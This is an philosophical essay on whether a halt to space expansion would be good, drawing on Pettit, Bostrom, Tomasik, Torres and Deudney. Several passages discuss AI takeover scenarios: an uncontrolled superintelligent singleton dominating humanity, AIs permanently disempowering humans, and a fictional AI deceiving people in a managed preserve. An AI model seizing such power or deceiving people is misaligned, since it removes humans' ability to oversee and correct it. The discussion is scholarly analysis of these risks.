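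*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) called this kind of power domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will in the other's choices that matter for a good life in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. His earlier paper, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), described freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

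Bostrom's almost invisible superintelligence is much like the well-meaning master. If nothing but its own good will holds it back, it dominates everyone. Limiting itself to a few security tasks doesn't necessarily help. In Pettit's example, lifeguards with a fixed plan for each kind of emergency would still dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

For republicans, the solution is to reduce the master's power, and making him kinder doesn't do that. This is a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to build a friendly superintelligence and then trust it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for republican liberty in artificial intelligence, also uses the example of a kind master.

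Republicans object only to uncontrolled power, so a singleton whose power is controlled would not dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what control requires. On one, effective rules that everyone knows must reliably limit the power. On the other, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit's example of the second is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice. Bob can then refuse her a drink without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

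A democratic world republic could meet either standard much more easily than a machine that nobody can overrule. Andrea can take back her key the next day, but people might never be able to take back power from a singleton that can defeat every internal threat. Its builders could try to limit it permanently, but the limits would have to hold even if the machine or its circumstances changed a great deal.

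A singleton without a ruler could also dominate people. Pettit imagined someone entering a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back up any customer who told the newcomer to leave. A moral code that everyone enforces could put dissenters in the same position everywhere on Earth.

Pettit's account also weakens the argument for forming a singleton early. He distinguished between an agent that already has power over you and the possibility that some agent will gain it. Today there is a risk that a group will one day dominate everyone. Creating an uncontrolled singleton to prevent this would replace possible domination with actual domination. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the singleton shares wealth fairly and the people living under it can control it.

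### Objections to the republican view

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority. As Pettit explains, Kolodny holds that people have a claim not to rank below any other person, and that it is a category mistake to say someone ranks below a collective body such as a state. The same may be true of an artificial agent. If so, a human dictator would make everyone else inferior, while a machine singleton could leave all humans equal to one another. But a superintelligence with a mind and interests of its own might be much more like a person than a state is, in which case Kolodny's argument would be less reassuring.

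Others deny that unused power makes anyone unfree. On the view Moen sets out, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you. A singleton that never interfered would then leave everyone completely free. Republicans reply that this misses what is wrong with having a master, but their view treats a wonderful life under a perfectly reliable guardian as a kind of servitude, which is a real problem for it.

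Parents have a lot of uncontrolled power over their children, and the relationship is usually very valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the relationship can still improve when parents have less of that power, as it did when the law began to give children rights. Similarly, a benevolent singleton could be much better than extinction or endless war but still worse than one its people control.

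### When nobody can leave

A halt could make domination worse by removing people's chance to leave. Republican theorists want to reduce either a master's uncontrolled power or people's dependence on the master, and being able to leave reduces dependence. Kolodny also thinks that a hierarchy is less objectionable if people can easily escape it. Even those who stay may benefit, since a ruler who could lose subjects has a reason to treat them well.

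Forbidding people to leave is also interference. Pettit counts moving to a new place of residence among the basic liberties, so a singleton that stops every departing ship is no longer a ruler who never interferes. People on Moen's side of the debate would agree that stopping the ships makes the would-be settlers less free.

But a halt to expansion under a law that everyone helps to control is not domination in the republican sense. Pettit also counts a liberty as basic only if everyone can exercise it at the same time. Moving to a space station might qualify, but claiming a galaxy wouldn't, because two people can't each own the same one. A democratic world republic could therefore ban private claims on galaxies without dominating anyone.

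Expansion doesn't always provide a way out either. If the singleton's power extends to every colony, settlers have the same ruler as before. Leaving a colony alone doesn't make it free. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an empire that neglects a colony but could intervene at any time. Most people would say the colony becomes freer when it wins independence, even if its new government passes more laws than the empire did. So halting expansion removes an escape only if the alternative to halting is to give up the singleton and let power disperse, which could restart the race for territory.

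If the singleton kept control wherever people went, domination could even be a reason not to expand. An uncontrolled singleton dominates 10¹⁸ people in Halt and ten billion times as many in Equal expansion. Someone who thinks that domination is bad for each person who suffers it, and that happy new lives don't make up for this, should prefer the smaller number.

### Who gets the stars

If a singleton does allow expansion, it has to decide who owns what. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought warned in 2025 that early settlers will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. Mistakes in dividing them could therefore last.

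One possible rule is that whoever arrives first becomes the owner. Forethought worries that this would put most of the universe in the hands of the few people most willing and able to grab it. Another rule is to give everyone alive at the time an equal share, with little opportunity to trade. Many shares would then go to people who have no use for them, waste them, or use them to do harm. People born later would get only what the owners chose to give them.

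Parfit's lecture contains an argument against the first rule. He imagined food falling from the sky, with more of it landing on some people than on others. The fact that it fell on you doesn't make it yours. Settlers could answer that they had worked for their stars. But if two groups work equally hard and one happens to find a much richer system, the difference between them is still due to luck. As Parfit recognized, the argument may show that the lucky group has no special claim to its wealth, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the same. A utilitarian could accept the whole argument and give the stars to whoever would produce the most wellbeing with them.

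Equal division also requires a decision about who counts. If 800 billion digital people have the same claims as 8 billion humans, the humans get about 1% of the stars. Anyone who can copy themselves can multiply their claims, unless the singleton fixes the list of claimants in advance. Forethought describes a similar problem with voting. If digital beings have full political rights and their population grows faster than the human population, they could soon control most of society. If humans own them instead, the digital beings may be much worse off than they could have been, and the inequality may be unjust in itself.

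A singleton could avoid dividing the stars unfairly by leaving all of them unclaimed. But this is levelling down applied to property, since it achieves equality only by letting no one own any. A temporary ban is easier to defend, because it gives people time to agree on a fair division and takes nothing away permanently.

Even a permanent ban wouldn't prevent the gap that Forethought describes between people with short, natural lives and people with very long enhanced or digital lives. If the Sun alone can power as many simulated minds as Bostrom estimated, a civilisation that never left the solar system could contain a version of Unequal expansion, with people at 80 living beside people at 800. That could be worse for relational equality than a gap between distant galaxies, because the far more capable people would find it much easier to dominate their neighbours than people in another galaxy.

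## The range of futures in which expansion halts, 2013–2025

A civilisation might stay small because its people are content at home, because it has collapsed, because a dictator forbids spaceflight, or because machines have taken everything beyond the solar system. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom offered a way to sort such futures, starting with whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity, by which he meant a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

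### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom divided existential catastrophes, which end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential, into four classes. "Humanity" here means all intelligent life that began on Earth, so it could survive even if machines replaced human beings. Every class except extinction allows some kind of halt in expansion.

| Class | Subclass | What happens | How expansion could stop |
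|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Nobody survives to expand |
| Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse | Civilisation loses much of its technology for good | Survivors can't leave Earth |
| Permanent stagnation | Plateauing | Progress levels off far below maturity | A regime blocks the necessary technology |
| Permanent stagnation | Recurrent collapse | Civilisation keeps falling and recovering | Each civilisation falls before it can settle other stars |
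| Flawed realisation | Unconsummated realisation | Humanity matures but makes poor use of its technology | A singleton that could settle galaxies stays at home |
| Flawed realisation | Ephemeral realisation | A good start contains the seeds of its own decay | Rival factions waste what they have and stall |
| Subsequent ruination | None | Later events destroy good prospects | Hostile aliens confine a civilisation that has begun to spread |

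A permanent collapse needs a special explanation. Bostrom expected survivors of even a nuclear war to rebuild eventually, unless they had lost something essential to recovery. Recurrent collapse needs a cause that brings down civilisation every time, however much people learn from earlier failures, but never kills everyone. If each recovery had a 90% chance of ending in another collapse, the chance of ten more collapses in a row would be 35%, and the chance of a hundred would be 0.003%.

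Plateauing also becomes less likely over longer periods, because civilisation has more time to escape the plateau or collapse. But a regime might prevent either with constant surveillance and drugs that control people's behaviour. Bostrom recognised that the same surveillance might be the only protection against a weapon that anyone could make, so a singleton created for safety could also stop progress.

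For Bostrom, a civilisation is technologically mature if it could easily and quickly develop and use the relevant technologies, whether or not it chooses to. A singleton that reaches maturity and then stays at home therefore isn't stagnating. Staying at home is a flawed realisation only if it is both dismal, meaning that it allows only a small part of the possible value, and irremediable, meaning that there is no feasible way to put this right later.

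A halt to expansion is certainly very bad on the total view, but no value is lost on the average view. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a singleton and still disagree about whether it had caused an existential catastrophe.

### Where the value judgement comes in

Bostrom accepted that the concept is partly evaluative. Extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, but the other two classes depend on what is valuable. He compared this to the concept of democracy. Nobody needs a moral theory to see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but some harder cases may require one.

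His example of an easy case is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Almost everyone would call this dismal. Halt is a harder case because its people have excellent lives.

The classification oddly separates two futures in which Earth's population is equally happy and never settles space. Banning further research today is an existential catastrophe by definition, but whether completing the research and then deciding not to build any probes counts as one depends on a value judgement. Someone who sees nothing desirable in further technology could reasonably ask what is lost under the ban. Bostrom said that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, but the name makes this easy to forget.

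Another difficult case is a civilisation in which every generation is free to leave but chooses to stay, so that it keeps its potential without ever using it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared definitions based on lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. This civilisation suffers a catastrophe if the definition is based on lost value, but not if it is based on lost potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also raises the question of whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, which matters here because the outcome results from a long series of ordinary decisions.

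*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value. Under this definition, how serious a ban on expansion is depends on what would probably have happened without it. Suppose a civilisation has an even chance of Equal expansion and will otherwise end up in Halt. On the total view, a permanent ban destroys nearly all the expected value of its future, so it could be catastrophic. If the chance of Equal expansion had been only one in a hundred billion, the same ban would destroy about 9%, a fairly small loss.

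These definitions affect what people should do. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, not as an absolute principle.

Suppose a cautious policy has a 90% chance of leading to Halt, and a bold one has a 50% chance of leading to Equal expansion. If either policy fails, everyone dies. If Halt is OK, maxipok favours the cautious policy by 90% to 50%. If Halt is an existential catastrophe, the cautious policy has no chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok favours the bold one.

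### Should extinction and plateauing share a name?

One critic in an online forum argued that people should discuss extinction and stagnation separately. In the critic's view, technological maturity matters mainly to people who want to create as many good lives as possible, such as total utilitarians and some prioritarians. Far more moral theories condemn extinction and collapse than condemn plateauing or flawed realisation. Discussing them all together could weaken the case for preventing extinction, because people who don't care about filling the universe may think the whole argument depends on that goal.

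*Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, also recommends separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction. It argues that the field's "techno-utopian approach" doesn't represent what most people want and calls for more democratic deliberation about the future.

The other moral outlooks that Bostrom listed in support of reducing existential risk mostly help the critic's case, because they count strongly against extinction and only weakly, if at all, against a halt. He suggested that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, that God might be displeased if we destroyed his creation, and that most people would support reducing existential risk if they thought about it carefully. But in Halt, nothing is destroyed, and humanity passes on its inheritance for a billion years. A well-informed majority might vote for it.

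The critic's objection is less convincing when a plateau stops more than just expansion. A ban on medical research is wrong on person-affecting views because it is bad for people alive today, and republicans will object to a dictator whatever they think about expanding into space.

### What a halted future could be like

The most attractive halted future is a flourishing Earth, such as Halt's version of the common-sense utopia in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). It would have to differ from today's world to last a billion years. Baum, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, concluded that a civilisation broadly like ours is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially given long-term astronomical changes. A flourishing Earth would eventually need technology to cope with a brightening Sun. A stagnant civilisation might lack this technology and die when the Earth becomes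 uninhabitable.

Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. If he is right, then even if Earth flourishes in Halt, it matters whether people there may change themselves as well as whether they may travel.

Another possibility is a managed preserve, where an artificial intelligence looks after people and decides what they see. *varieties of doom* describes a "terrarium" run by CelestAI, a fictional superintelligence, where people may be talking to CelestAI in disguise without knowing it. They could all have a wellbeing of 80 and still be badly deceived about their lives. If some of their apparent friends have no experiences, the preserve also contains fewer lives than it seems to. Plans that openly reserve a region for humans would at least avoid the deception.

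A stagnant autocracy would be much less pleasant, but it might not begin with an obvious disaster. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a totalitarian regime could take permanent control with little or no bloodshed or economic damage, and also mentions worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. Suppose such a regime halts expansion and reduces wellbeing from 80 to 20. On the total view, the drop in wellbeing removes 6 × 10¹⁹ points, which is very little compared with the roughly 8 × 10²⁹ forfeited by halting expansion. On most other theories, the oppression would be the main problem.

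Bostrom also described a rich world in which machines that don't experience anything have replaced people. The machines might settle every reachable galaxy, so physical expansion wouldn't stop. But the future would contain no conscious lives, so on the total view it would be worth exactly as much as Extinction. As the article on catastrophes warns, people might choose this future because they didn't realise that the machines couldn't feel. A less extreme version would have some conscious minds, but far fewer or far less happy ones than there could have been.

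### A comfortable humanity with almost nothing

Nesov (2025) argued in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if AI development continues on its current course, humans may well survive and have excellent lives by today's standards, while AIs permanently take nearly all of the universe.

The argument is mainly that a mature superintelligence would need to care about humans only a little to look after them, because doing so would take a minute fraction of its resources and it wouldn't need anything from them. By contrast, the species most at risk of extinction today are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them. Nesov compared the superintelligence's concern to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could preserve safely with almost no resources. AIs might acquire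 this much concern from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts to give them human values.

However comfortable people were, their small share of resources would impose hard physical limits. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so they couldn't develop into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. Their share would also limit how long they could live once the stars had burned out. Nesov thought humanity could get much more of the universe by postponing the creation of rival AIs, perhaps for a thousand years.

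Some readers thought this outcome required the AIs to care about humans by just the right amount, because humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less and would share real power if the AIs cared slightly more. Another reader compared the sunlight that Earth needs to a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which the billionaire wouldn't miss but still doesn't give to strangers. One reply was that there are far more good causes than billionaires can pay for, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, very noticeable cause that would take few resources to support.

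That reply is reasonable if the AIs care about humanity at all, but a superintelligence that preserved humanity with as few resources as possible might not spare the people alive today. In the same discussion, a defender of the argument admitted that such a superintelligence might use up the Earth first and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The interruption would hardly matter on the total view, but on a person-affecting view it would be as bad as Extinction, because everyone alive today would die.

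Whether permanent disempowerment is a halt depends on who counts as humanity. Bostrom included all intelligent life from Earth, so AIs that filled the galaxies with happy minds would be part of an expanding humanity. Nesov excluded AIs that were too alien, unless humanity's descendants understood them properly and accepted them as a good part of their future. On the total view, the result would be like Unequal expansion if the AIs had wonderful lives and like Halt if they had no experiences.

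### Would a singleton leave the universe empty?

*How singleton contradicts longtermism*, a 2025 forum post, argues that even a singleton with good values would create hardly any new people. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the future, partly because so many people could live in it. The post points out that a superintelligence, not today's longtermists, would decide whether those people exist.

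The post predicts that the first superintelligence will become a singleton. Agents with different values could interfere with almost any goal it had, so it would try not to create agents it couldn't fully control. Rules against harming others wouldn't solve the problem, because an unaligned singleton, one that didn't share human values, would get around them, and an aligned one might cause more suffering by obeying them than by choosing the best option. Any agents the singleton did create probably wouldn't be conscious, because they wouldn't need to be. The post concludes that the world would probably become morally empty.

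This is plausible for a singleton whose goals have nothing to do with people, but much less so for an aligned one, because creating people with good lives could be one of its goals. If it accepted the total view, it would choose even a very risky gamble on Equal expansion over Halt. Settlers might not be much of a threat, because a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy. The settlers would also need to be conscious to have good lives, even though machines may not need consciousness to mine asteroids.

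The argument is stronger for a singleton that cares only about people who already exist. It would have no reason to create new people for their own sake, and might well avoid the risk. But it would still look after everyone alive, so its world would be small but inhabited.

The post's only reply argued that if a singleton is the most likely outcome, a longtermist can conclude that an aligned singleton is the only real chance of a good long-term future, and that creating one should be the priority, however poor the odds. According to the reply, many people who worked on AI safety before large language models thought this way. A longtermist can therefore consistently expect a singleton, but the reply doesn't answer the claim that even an aligned singleton would create almost no people.

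### A scale from utopia to dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, divided possible futures into seven levels. Soares estimated how likely each would be if humans never built superintelligence or greatly increased their own intelligence, and no aliens overpowered them. The percentages below come from his odds.

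| Outcome | Definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the accessible universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the accessible universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
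| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | As good as conscious meh, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares described his numbers as rough and unstable. They also leave out the fate he considered most likely for humans without superintelligence, which is that aliens, or AI built by aliens, would eventually overpower them. He put the chance of this at 80%, which leaves only about a 3% chance that humans would keep control of their future and achieve a strong utopia.

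His optimism about the remaining cases depended partly on room to expand. If groups could always leave failing institutions and try something new elsewhere, he expected people of ordinary intelligence to eventually settle a great many stars. Without that freedom, he saw a large risk that civilisation would get permanently stuck in a bad state. A halt to expansion could therefore make life on Earth worse as well as prevent lives elsewhere.

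The scale sets a very high standard for anyone who accepts the total view. Filling the accessible universe with Bostrom's 10⁵² simulated lives, even if only fairly happy, would be far better than the 10²⁸ excellent lives in Equal expansion. Equal expansion and Halt would both rank no higher than "conscious meh".

But Soares and Bensinger didn't build a theory of value into the scale, and Bensinger encouraged readers to use their own. On a person-affecting view, Halt could be a strong utopia if people alive today had nothing more to gain from space. On the average view, it could be one if no feasible future had an average wellbeing much above 80.

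### Humanity as a shared project

The philosopher Robert Adams's view of humanity as a shared project offers a very different way to judge a halt. In the passage Bostrom quoted, Adams wrote that the shape of human history matters, as well as how well people live at any particular time. On this view, two halted futures could have the same wellbeing scores but differ greatly in value.

Some halts would end all or a large part of the project. If unconscious machines replaced everyone, nobody would be left to continue it. A regime that banned research would end what Adams called the "potentially endless" quests for scientific and philosophical understanding, even if art and family life went on.

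Other parts of the project might be completed without leaving the solar system. A mature civilisation could have little left to learn about the laws of nature, and it might achieve a just and peaceful society that it only had to maintain. Bostrom thought humanity's story was still far from its natural end, which is a good reason not to stop now but a weaker reason to keep expanding after a million years of discovery.

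If people flourished on Earth and chose to stay there, the project would be limited but not over. They would miss out on the cultures that might have developed around other stars, but they could keep developing their own. Permanent disempowerment is harder to judge. People could still do science, make art and raise children, but AIs would make the decisions that shaped history. A scientist might spend a lifetime on a problem that the AIs had solved long ago. The project would largely be over if it requires people to direct their own history.

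Expansion could damage the project too. The settlers in Unequal expansion might have minds so different from ours that they cared nothing for Earth's traditions or history. They would have far better lives than the people in Halt, but they might continue much less of what Adams valued.

Adams also described the project as generally shared by the human race. Settling space becomes part of it only if enough people adopt that ambition. A singleton that stopped a few enthusiasts might therefore do the project little harm, but one that stopped something most people had worked towards for generations would do a great deal of harm.

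## Suffering and untouched nature as reasons not to expand, 2017–2023

Most theories that accept a halt do so on the grounds that little or nothing would be lost. Some writers go further and argue that a civilisation that stayed small could be better than one that filled the galaxies. They fear that expansion would multiply suffering or lead to wars between distant societies, or they think that lifeless worlds are worth leaving alone.

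Nobody is miserable in Equal expansion, so the arguments from suffering and war are reasons to doubt that a civilisation that expanded would end up with anything like it.

### How expansion could multiply suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he kept revising until 2019, Tomasik (2011) estimated a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He counted only suffering, so happiness could not offset it.

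Some of the suffering would come from wildlife. Settlers might bring animals to planets they had made habitable, and in many species most of the young die in pain soon after birth. Simulations could add much more suffering. A civilisation with the computing power of whole stars might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn where aliens are likely to live, or simulate battles to plan a war. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them would feel pain. Ordinary programs that learn from reward and punishment might suffer too, if they work enough like the pain circuits in brains. Tomasik thought digital minds would arrive long before anyone could make a planet habitable, which takes thousands of years.

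Space travel could also relieve suffering, for instance if humans rescued miserable animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and Tomasik thought that expansion would probably increase suffering even if every planet had them. Life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would fall only if very few of those minds suffered.

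Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. This can happen even in a mostly happy future, because a tiny share of a vast population is still many people. Sotala and Gloor distinguished this from a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all of history. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept a miserable minority for the sake of a much larger number of happy lives, but would never accept a miserable majority.

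None of this requires cruelty. Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and a superintelligence that cared only about humans, or about nothing that can suffer, might build workers that feel pain because pain guides behaviour efficiently. Even a utilitarian superintelligence might send out suffering robots rather than take the time to design painless ones, if it thought the delay would do more harm.

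The same observation about farming gives some reason for hope. If people cause suffering mainly for convenience, better technology may remove the motive, as machines have reduced the demand for forced labour. Sotala and Gloor also discussed an argument by Shulman that some civilisations might deliberately create minds built for intense pleasure or intense pain. Even a slight preference for pleasure could make pleasure outweigh pain overall. But this would not prevent an s-risk, because a small share of minds built for pain could suffer more than everyone in Earth's history.

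A singleton could prevent these outcomes or cause them. It could forbid cruel simulations everywhere, which a world of rival powers could not. But it has no equals whose cooperation it needs, so it has less reason to develop sympathy for others. This is a stronger argument for conditions on who controls expansion and which minds they may create than for a permanent halt.

Tomasik did not want to block expansion. He expected the people who pursued the technology to end up with most of the power, so he preferred a bargain that let them settle space if they took precautions against suffering. Such a bargain would also do some good if his 70% estimate was wrong.

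### How much weight suffering needs

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, adopted a method from the researcher David Althaus for deciding whether a future with some suffering is worth having. It compares how much good we expect for each unit of bad with how much more the bad matters to us. To find the second number, we can ask how many people would have to live in a utopia before we would create a world in which 100 others suffer terribly. Someone who answers 100,000 gives suffering about 1,000 times as much weight as happiness.

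We can apply this to Equal expansion by supposing that a fraction *f* of its people have a wellbeing of −80 instead of 80. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the average life is worth

80 × (1 − *f*) − 80 × *f* × *w*

This is negative when *w* is greater than (1 − *f*) / *f*. If everyone in Halt still has a wellbeing of 80, Halt becomes better than Equal expansion at almost exactly the same point.

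| Share of settlers who are miserable | Weight on suffering needed to prefer Halt |
|---|---|
| One in 10 | 9 |
| One in 100 | 99 |
| One in 1,000 | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

The number of settlers makes almost no difference, because adding settlers increases happiness and misery in the same proportion. The intensity of the misery does matter, and at −800 the weight needed is only a tenth as large. On some views, no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, so a single life of such suffering among the settlers would rule out expansion.

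These figures assume that nobody in Halt is miserable. If the same share of people were miserable there, any weight large enough to make Halt better than Equal expansion would also make Extinction better than Halt. Someone who prefers Halt on these grounds therefore needs a reason to think misery would be rarer at home. A small civilisation might be easier to watch over, but the Sun alone could power a vast number of simulated minds, so a ban on leaving the solar system would do little good without limits on what people could simulate inside it.

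Counting animals could change the result even without giving suffering extra weight. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which today's mixture of humans, farm animals and wild animals spread through space. Insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one. When the model weighted each creature by its number of neurons, the future was good on balance. When it used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more influence, the future was bad. They had little confidence in many of the model's other assumptions, so this mostly shows how sensitive such estimates are to the assumptions behind them.

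### Leaving the decision to later generations

Brauner and Grosse-Holz still concluded that preventing extinction has positive expected value on most views that care about total welfare. One of their reasons was that future people may share our considered values, or care about things we think neither good nor bad, but are very unlikely to want exactly what we think terrible. If those people can shape the world as they like, they would probably create more of what we value than of what we hate.

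This is a reasonable argument about what people will do on purpose, but it is less reassuring about side effects, and factory farming came about as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledged that indifference could do great harm, and that the future might look bad to someone who gave suffering much more weight than happiness.

They also considered whether we should keep humanity alive so that wiser people can later decide about expanding into space. Those people could stay at home if they found that expansion would be terrible, whereas extinction removes the choice. But a small improvement on today would not be enough, because they would need good values, an accurate idea of what expansion would be like, and enough coordination to prevent anyone from leaving.

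The main problem is that people who met all these requirements would probably also settle space humanely. The worst futures come from cruel or indifferent agents, who would not choose to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore thought the option to stop had fairly little value. In their model, the value of the future had a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option added only 0.07.

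A singleton would solve the coordination problem but not the problem of values. If the singleton has good judgement, this argument favours delaying expansion over halting it permanently, as Bostrom's case for keeping options open did. Delay has little value under a singleton with bad judgement, unless it gives others time to change the singleton's values or replace it.

Space may also not stay empty if humans stay at home. If aliens or another species from Earth would settle it instead, someone who fears suffering has to compare their expansion with ours. Tomasik gave an example in which alien settlement causes one unit of suffering and settlement guided by human values causes half a unit. He supposed that settlement from Earth has a 50% chance of being guided by human values and is otherwise as bad as alien settlement, so it causes 0.75 units on average. Staying at home is then better unless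 the chance of aliens coming is above 75%, and he thought it hard to be that confident that they would come.

### War between distant societies

In 2018 Torres, who writes about existential risk, argued in the journal *Futures* and in an article for Nautilus that settling space could lead to catastrophic war. Settlers on different worlds would evolve apart, and would speed this up by altering their bodies and brains. They would develop different languages, religions and governments, until they could no longer understand one another's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Societies that can't trust each other build up their defences, and each may mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead even peaceful societies to war.

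Within a country, people can escape this problem by giving a government enough power to keep the peace. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a government a Leviathan. Torres thought distance would make a Leviathan impossible in space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and the news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Threats of retaliation might not keep the peace either. With billions of societies in range, a victim might not know who had attacked, and a society that feared a devastating attack would have a reason to strike first.

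Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion about space settlement: "the longer the delay, the better". Torres reached it by choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Torres accepted that people will have to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so this isn't quite an argument for a permanent halt, though a delay of almost a billion years would be hard to distinguish from Halt.

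The same blog post objects that distance could make war less likely. Societies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and a crowded Earth might be more dangerous than scattered colonies. It also criticises Torres for relying on a chain of possible but far-fetched events. Nobody can rule out a war between the stars, but the same is true of a war on Earth.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, gave a much longer reply. He thought that beings who had moved beyond biology would lose the aggression that natural selection gave their ancestors. He also doubted that wars between stars would be practical. An invader would have to send its forces across light years, and the defenders could destroy whatever it had come for. Anyone who wanted resources could get them from billions of undefended stars instead. As for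 weapons that could destroy a galaxy, pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release, and the process would last at least ten million years.

This argument answers the fear of plunder well. It is less convincing about wars that start from mistrust, because a frightened society can attack a neighbour without wanting its resources. Ćirković's claim that aggression will disappear is at least as speculative as Torres's claim that it will spread.

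Ćirković's moral objection is harder to answer. People who stay on Earth can also alter their bodies and minds, and will probably become far more varied. If variety leads to war, it should be more dangerous on one planet, where enemies can easily reach each other. Torres's argument would then justify suppressing differences on Earth, by force if necessary. Ćirković found this repugnant, and pointed out that many of history's worst atrocities were attempts to impose uniformity. He noted that much of this objection might also apply to Bostrom's singleton.

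He added that a civilisation confined to Earth would be an easy target for any aliens that did expand, though Torres had assumed there were none.

### *Dark Skies* and a federation of colonies

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against settlement in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). He opposed building colonies, mining asteroids and putting weapons in space, but supported space science, protection from asteroids, and satellites that monitor the climate and check compliance with arms treaties.

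Deudney described six ways settling the solar system could cause a catastrophe. It could lead to new and more violent wars. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Colonies might abandon restraints on dangerous technology, totalitarian governments might arise, and settlers might evolve into hostile strangers. Sixth, settlement could have disastrous effects that nobody had foreseen.

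Deudney concluded that humanity should avoid ambitious expansion "for at least several centuries" (quoted in Milligan 2024, *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*). *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* describes the restraint he wanted as lasting "possibly forever". His reasons support a long delay better than a permanent halt, because most of them concern the weakness of human institutions, which could improve.

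Deudney's argument is a particular problem for the hope that a singleton could manage expansion. He thought that a world government with no outside enemies would have little need for military power. On this view, independent colonies would confront it with rivals again, which could end its supremacy, and it might turn to repression to defend itself, which could end its people's freedom.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agreed that expansion without government would be dangerous. But he argued that humanity needs a federal world government anyway, to deal with problems such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He argued that this government could admit colonies as they were founded, so they would never become outside rivals. His model was the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 while guaranteeing each new state a republican government. Crawford acknowledged that the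 country had fought a civil war and that its democracy had recently come under strain.

Distance is not a serious obstacle to Crawford's federation within the solar system. A message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787. But Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the history of large empires, that a government can hold together only if messages take no more than about three months to cross its territory. A message to the nearest other star would take more than four years. The federation is therefore a good reason to allow settlement of the solar system once a suitable government exists, but it doesn't answer Torres's worry about expansion to other stars.

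Milligan doubted that humanity could give up expansion even if it should, just as knowing that nuclear weapons are extremely dangerous has not been enough to get rid of them. He thought the danger from asteroids might be temporary, since the technology that could aim one at Earth could also deflect it. He also argued that research on other planets helps people understand Earth's climate. Scientists recognised the greenhouse effect partly through studying Venus, and a large research programme probably needs much other activity in space to support it. He thought expansion would most likely be beneficial overall, with some serious drawbacks.

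Gottlieb weighed the dangers Deudney described against the chance that colonies would save humanity from extinction. A disaster that kills everyone on Earth might spare a colony, and a distant colony is safer than a near one, though a hostile artificial intelligence could probably follow people wherever they went. He took the risk of war with very different settlers seriously, but pointed out that we have to compare it with the risks of staying. People will probably alter their bodies and build superintelligent machines whether or not they settle Mars.

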